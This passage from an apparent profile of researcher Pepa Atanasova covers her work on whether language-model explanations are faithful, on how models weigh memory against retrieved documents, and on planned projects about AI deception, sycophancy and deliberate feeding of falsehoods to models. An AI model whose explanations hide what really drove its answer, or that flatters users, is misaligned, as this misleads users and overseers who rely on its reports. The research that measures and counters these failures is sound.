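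Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), first measures how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of label x before and after the insertion, and TVD is the total variation distance. In one example, Llama 2-70B read about a carriage pulled by four horses and had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the probability of "neutral" fell from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent and that of "contradiction" rose from 23.6 to 94.4. The TVD is therefore (0.701 + 0.708)/2, or about 0.70. The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model can't raise its score by copying everything, because it would then mention harmless words as often as influential ones.

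The new score, CCT, reversed some of the old results. By the original test, Llama 2-70B was most faithful on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, with 24.1 per cent of its explanations unfaithful compared with 29.3 per cent on e-SNLI. But its CCT score was much lower on ECQA (.083) than on e-SNLI (.411). The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned nearly everything.

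### The counterfactual test on newer models

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 random insertions per dataset. Large models still failed at times. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It assigned a 99.8 per cent probability to the answer that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model assigned a 93.8 per cent probability to the answer that he was outdoors, and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

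The study also found a flaw in the correlation score. Few random words change a large model's prediction (only 1.4 per cent did so for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE), and when influential words are that rare, mentioning harmless words lowers the score more than omitting influential ones. Short explanations therefore tended to score better. To correct for this, the researchers requested explanations of several lengths and measured how well, across all of them, a mention separates influential words from harmless ones. On both this measure and the older ones, larger models were more faithful than smaller models of the same family.

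Parcalabescu and Frank had seen no such trend, but they tested far fewer models and examples. The larger study is better evidence, at least for everyday common-sense tasks. Siegel and colleagues point out that in such tasks, an accurate model's real reason is usually one that people would accept, so there is little need to conceal it. The trend may not hold where people would reject the real reason, such as a bias.

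Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reported a less favourable result in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They built cases where they knew which explanation was faithful, altering the facts available to a model so that one version treated the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both versions should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so each one's explanation is unfaithful to the other. A good test should give a version's own explanation the higher score. All seven measures they tried, including the counterfactual test with random words, often did no better than chance. However, their formula puts yes/no tests at a disadvantage because it counts a tie as a failure, and the counterfactual test produces a tie whenever the inserted word leaves the answer unchanged.

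Other researchers have adapted the test to new purposes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version for models that read images, in which the edit removes an object from the picture and a language model checks whether the explanations mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), again including Camburu, used the test to train models. They rewarded two models of about eight billion parameters for mentioning insertions that had changed their answers and for leaving out those that had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as .664.

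The skill carried over to datasets held out of training, where the correlation reached .691, but much less well from one kind of insertion to another. After training on random words, Llama 3.1-8B became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on stated opinions did not improve disclosure of the influence of random words. The models may have learned to report a particular kind of insertion rather than their reasons in general.

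Atanasova's later work supports part of the criticism. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), she, Sun and colleagues trained three models to do better on various faithfulness measures. They found that improving a model on one text-based measure did not always improve it on the others. She has also looked for ways to make explanations more faithful. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), she and Wang had models revise the explanations they first wrote.

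### Two awards and a book

Atanasova's thesis won the first Best Dissertation Award from Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research laboratories. She received it in Edinburgh on 24 October 2023, with 3,000 euros from the publisher Springer. According to Informatics Europe (2023), 19 theses were nominated, each chosen by its own institution. Two committee members reviewed each thesis, and the full committee then ranked the seven that both had judged excellent. The announcement doesn't give the committee's reasons for its choice, and its description of the thesis is Atanasova's own.

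On 7 December she also won the ELLIS PhD Award, from a European network of AI researchers. She shared it with Robert Geirhos of the University of Tübingen, who had compared human and machine vision, and each received 2,500 euros. ELLIS (2023) credited her with setting a new task, in which a model explains its fact-checking verdict in free text, and with devising the first method for it, though that method, from 2020, selected existing sentences instead of writing new ones. ELLIS also praised her work on automatically generating difficult test cases that expose a model's flaws.

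The Informatics Europe prize included an invitation to publish the thesis with Springer, which released Atanasova's revised 190-page version in 2024. A bookseller's listing gives the date as 6 April.

### The right to explanation

At the Edinburgh ceremony, Atanasova argued that responsible progress in AI depends on transparency. In 2024, while still a postdoctoral researcher, she gave a talk at her department on the public demand for transparency. She focused on the right to explanation, the idea that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to know the reasons for it.

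The abstract in DIKU's *Navigating the Right to Explanation in AI* raises the question of whether current explanation methods can meet the growing demand. It gives no direct answer, but it previews diagnostic methods that expose the "vulnerabilities and shortcomings" of explanations, with the faithfulness of free-text explanations as the main example. Atanasova evidently thought the existing methods needed testing before anyone relied on them. For instance, someone refused a loan could receive a fluent explanation that omits the deciding detail, and would then have no sound basis for challenging the refusal.

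## On the Copenhagen faculty since 2024: what models know, what they read and when they mislead

In September 2024 Atanasova became a tenure-track assistant professor in the department where she had taken her doctorate. In the department's announcement (DIKU, 2024), Augenstein, who heads its language-processing section, pointed to the growing need for skills in the field and called the department fortunate to keep her. Atanasova said she planned to concentrate on explanation techniques that make models fairer and more transparent, and looked forward to teaching data science to people in industry. She signed a job notice of 20 June 2026, *Postdoc position on Foundations for Emergent AI Deception* (Atanasova, 2026), with the same title.

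She had mostly tested whether an explanation matched a model's behaviour, but she and her colleagues had already begun to also study where the model's answer came from.

### Memory against document

Context utilisation is how far a language model uses the text it is given rather than its parametric knowledge, or memory. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that is asked where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters and is given a document that places them in Ankara. The model's parametric knowledge points to Newport, but if it relies on the document, it will answer "Ankara".

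Here the model's memory is right and the document is wrong, but the reverse would be true of a fact that changed last week. Such conflicts matter for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and passes them to the model along with the question. An automated fact-checker that looks up evidence works this way, and its search is wasted if the model then answers from memory. The model's explanation may not reveal the problem, because it can cite a document that had no effect on the answer.

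Atanasova's CV lists two conference papers from 2024 on the knowledge stored in models. In one, she, Haeun Yu and Augenstein proposed a common framework for attribution methods, which try to trace that knowledge. *DYNAMICQA*, led by Sara Vera Marjanović, studied conflicts within a model's own knowledge and found that models given retrieved text struggle most with facts that change over time.

### Evidence from real searches

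Many studies of context utilisation had relied on artificial documents like the one about Ankara. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared such documents with what a search engine returns. Lovisa Hagström of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden led the work, and Atanasova, Augenstein and Lioma were among the co-authors. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025.

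For a dataset called DRUID, the team collected 1,329 fact-checked claims from seven sources. For each claim they took the fact-checker's summary, then searched Google and Bing, split the pages into paragraphs and kept those that a ranking program placed highest. This gave up to five passages per claim and 5,490 claim-passage pairs in all. Two crowdworkers labelled each pair for whether the passage was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear stance or contained too little to settle the claim.

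The two artificial datasets in the comparison were much tidier. CounterFact swaps a single fact in a template sentence, for instance making Thomas Ong a citizen of Pakistan instead of Singapore. In ConflictQA, language models wrote the claims and much of the evidence. The answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave without seeing any evidence conflicted with the supporting evidence in 97 per cent of CounterFact cases and 58 per cent of DRUID cases. The paper calls such conflicts rare in retrieved text, although they occurred in more than half of the DRUID cases.

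To measure how much a passage influenced a model, the team compared the probabilities of the answers "True", "False" and "None" before and after the model saw it. Each change counts as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ = (after − before)/(1 − before) if the probability rose

Δ = (after − before)/before if it fell

The score, called ACU, is the average of the three values, with the sign reversed for answers that the passage should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from .30 to .80 while "True" falls from .60 to .15 and "None" from .10 to .05. The three values are .71, −.75 and −.50. Reversing the signs for "True" and "None", which should fall, gives an ACU of (.71 + .75 + .50)/3, or about .65.

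On the artificial datasets, Llama and Pythia 6.9B used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, which often moved the probabilities in the wrong direction. On DRUID, refuting evidence rarely had this effect, and supporting evidence had less influence. Part of the contrast may come from how the artificial sets were made, since an older Llama model had written the ConflictQA claims. A developer who relied on those sets would have expected models to resist contrary evidence, which they seldom did with real passages.

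Hagström and colleagues also looked for properties of a passage that predict how much a model uses it, such as its length, its readability and the number of words it shares with the claim. None predicted this well on DRUID. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more influence than others, perhaps because they address the claim directly and in assertive language. Long refuting passages had less influence on Llama. These are correlations, so lengthening a passage would not necessarily weaken its effect. Because DRUID includes fact-checkers' articles, it is also somewhat easier than checking a new claim, for which no such article exists yet.

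### Can highlights reveal the source?

A highlight explanation could show a reader which source a model used, by marking "Ankara" when the model copied it from the document. In 2020 Atanasova had tested how faithful highlights were by masking words, but she had no correct explanation to compare them with. Sun and colleagues therefore built cases in which the correct source is known. If a model answers "Newport" without a document and "Ankara" with one, the document must have supplied the second answer. *Computational Linguistics* accepted the study in March 2026.

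The team gave a model one document that contradicted its memory, one irrelevant document (about a wrestling company in Santiago), two documents that contradicted its memory in different ways, or one irrelevant and one contradictory document. They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets.

Three of the four highlighting methods were already in use. Feature ablation blanks out one word at a time, like Occlusion in the 2020 study. Integrated Gradients changes the input step by step from blanks to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. The third uses attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one.

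The fourth method, MechLight, was new. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain what it does. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each gather information from earlier words in their own way. If the model has answered "Ankara", MechLight gives each head a score:

S = (the head's contribution to "Ankara") − (its contribution to "Newport")

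MechLight then highlights the words that the highest-scoring head attended to most. If one head adds 2.0 to the score for "Ankara" and 0.5 to the score for "Newport", while another adds 3.0 and 2.9, MechLight chooses the first head because it favours "Ankara" by 1.5, compared with only 0.1 for the second.

The researchers first measured how well the scores of the top five words in the document indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the document. With one contradictory document, feature ablation typically removed 19.8 per cent of the uncertainty about the source, MechLight 16.5 per cent, and Integrated Gradients and attention only about 9 per cent each. If the two sources are equally common, removing 20 per cent is about as informative as a clue that is right three times in four, and removing 9 per cent is about as informative as one that is right two times in three. MechLight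 came second on this measure in this situation, although the paper's abstract ranks it first in all four situations.

MechLight was better at showing which of two documents the model had used. It removed 24.9 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9 per cent for feature ablation. But when the documents were long, every method was biased towards one position. MechLight and attention favoured the first document, and the other two methods favoured the second, even after the researchers swapped the order. The bias could come from the models, the methods or both.

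The last test measured whether a method could find the exact answer in the text. The score is the average of 1/rank, so an answer word ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked fourth as .25. With one contradictory document, the median was .345 for MechLight, .310 for Integrated Gradients and .175 for feature ablation. Integrated Gradients was thus fairly good at finding the answer word but poor at showing whether the model had taken its answer from the document. When the researchers read 200 failures, they often found the highlights on words such as "The", on the question or on a name next to the answer.

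These results are a warning to anyone who uses highlights to check a system's sources, though they cover a narrow range of cases. Every document contained a short answer that contradicted the model's memory. If the document and the model's memory had both given Newport as the answer, the researchers could not have known which one the model used. MechLight also requires the two competing answers in advance, which a user often would not have.

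### Explanations that draw on both sources

Models often draw on both memory and the document they are given when they answer. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) tracked this mixture word by word through a written explanation. Earlier researchers had looked for a single direction in a model's internal representation, with memory at one end and the document at the other. On that scale, more of one always means less of the other, so it cannot represent cases where both contribute strongly.

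Islam and his supervisors instead learned two directions at right angles, one for each source. At each word they measured the size of the representation along the memory direction, m, and along the document direction, d. The balance is

(m − d)/(m + d)

which is 1 if only memory contributes and −1 if only the document does. With m = 3 and d = 1 it is 0.5.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The explanations drew on both sources, but slightly more on memory. Near the final answer, the balance moved towards the document if the two sources conflicted and towards memory if they agreed. Explanations with invented content leaned strongly towards memory. When the researchers intervened along the memory direction, the models invented less. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that the direction contributes to the errors. The balance loses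 some of the detail that the two directions were meant to capture, because it is 0 whether both contributions are large or both are small.

### Having a model revise its explanation

Atanasova and Yingming Wang, whom she lists in *Teaching* as her master's student, also tried to repair unfaithful explanations. Their method, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, needs no further training. A model answers a question, explains its answer, and then rewrites the explanation in response to feedback, up to three times.

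Wang and Atanasova compared two kinds of feedback. One was the model's own critique of its explanation, and the other was a list of the five input words that had mattered most for its answer. They obtained the list by asking the model, by using its attention weights or by applying Integrated Gradients. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 cases from each of three datasets.

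The only test of faithfulness was the counterfactual test from 2023, which checks whether an explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer. GPT-4o wrote 20 versions of every case, adding an adjective or adverb to each. The table gives the average over all models and datasets after three rounds.

| Explanation | Unfaithful, of cases where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.8% |
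| Most typical of 20 first versions | 49.7% |
| Revised after the model's own critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model named | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from attention weights | 36.0% |
| Revised with words from Integrated Gradients | 36.3% |

Word lists worked much better than critiques. Asking the model for the words worked almost as well as computing them, so the method can be used with commercial models whose internals are closed. Most of the gain came in the first round. Critiques sometimes failed altogether, as on e-SNLI, where Falcon's rate rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.0 per cent.

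Wang and Atanasova concluded that the models could revise their explanations to better reflect their actual reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the feedback closely resembles the test. If the word "blue" changes an answer, it will probably be on the list of important words, and a model that has just received the list will probably mention it. The explanation then passes, even if the rest of it is as misleading as before. Explanations also grew longer with each round, which makes any given word more likely to appear. But length can't explain the whole gain, because critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that they used only one test.

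### Plans for deception and false information

Atanasova received funding for two larger projects in 2026. The public descriptions are job notices from the spring and summer, so they contain plans but no findings.

The first, DeceptionWeb, is about how deception emerges when people and AI systems interact. Atanasova leads it with Ingo Zettler, a psychologist at the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science, and the economist Egor Starkov. The University of Copenhagen funds it with a Convergence Grant of 3,836,644 kroner. According to ELLIS's *Postdoc position on Foundations for Emergent Deception in Human-AI Interaction*, the team wants to combine machine learning, behavioural psychology and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. It plans to run controlled experiments and develop methods that use a model's internal workings to detect deceptive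 behaviour.

The notice does not define deception. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data misleads its user, but most definitions of deception also require something like an aim to create a false belief. An unfaithful explanation can also mislead a reader without any such aim, so Atanasova's existing tests would not by themselves identify deception. The plan provides for two postdoctoral researchers and a student assistant. Atanasova and Zettler are to supervise one of the postdoctoral researchers, whose 21-month position was due to start on 1 October 2026 or soon after.

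In the second project, Atanasova and Augenstein plan to study how language models learn false information and how to prevent it. The Independent Research Fund Denmark awarded the project 6,335,736 kroner. In *PhD and postdoc positions on Explainable AI at University of Copenhagen*, Augenstein divides the work between two recruits, each employed for three years from about September 2026. The postdoctoral researcher is to map the kinds of false information that models use at different stages, from training to deployment. The doctoral student is to develop mechanistic interpretability methods that limit the harm from attackers who deliberately feed a model falsehoods.

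This is the reverse of the Newport example, in which the model's memory was reliable and the document was false. If the falsehood is in the model's weights, an accurate document has to override the model's memory, and Atanasova's work on context utilisation suggests that it won't always do so.

### Students, offices and talks

Atanasova's CV of May 2026 lists six doctoral students. Haeun Yu studies the knowledge stored in models' parameters and how models use context, Jingyi Sun studies explanation techniques, and Sekh Mainul Islam studies what happens inside language models during training. All three joined through ExplainYourself, Augenstein's European project on fact-checking. The other three began in 2026. Katarzyna Lyczek, with Atanasova as main supervisor, works on the theory behind mechanistic interpretability. Jean Seo studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what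 they want to hear. Innovation Fund Denmark funds Cristiana Lazar's work with the software company Zendesk on customer-service assistants that retrieve documents. Atanasova also co-supervises a postdoctoral researcher, Lenka Tetkova.

Atanasova is secretary, for 2026 to 2028, of the special interest group on representation learning in the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society. She was named a chair of the industry track at EMNLP 2026 and a publication chair for EACL 2027, the association's European conference. At the university, she runs a master's course on fairness and transparency in machine learning and helps direct a data science programme for professionals.

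Atanasova's *Invited Talks* list includes "When Explanations Lie" twice, at an ELLIS workshop on the safety and security of language models in December 2025 and at a Huawei event in Helsinki in March 2026. She gave "Reality Check of LLM-driven Fact Verification", which shares its theme with the DRUID study's title, at the Digital Tech Summit in November 2025. The list has no abstracts, so her aims are clearer from other statements. According to a speaker biography from her time on the faculty, her research aims to show how fact-checking models store knowledge and use the evidence they receive, in order to help people reach "well-informed factual judgments" despite online misinformation. On her website, she writes that explanation techniques should allow precise inspection of a model and meet the needs of the people who use it.
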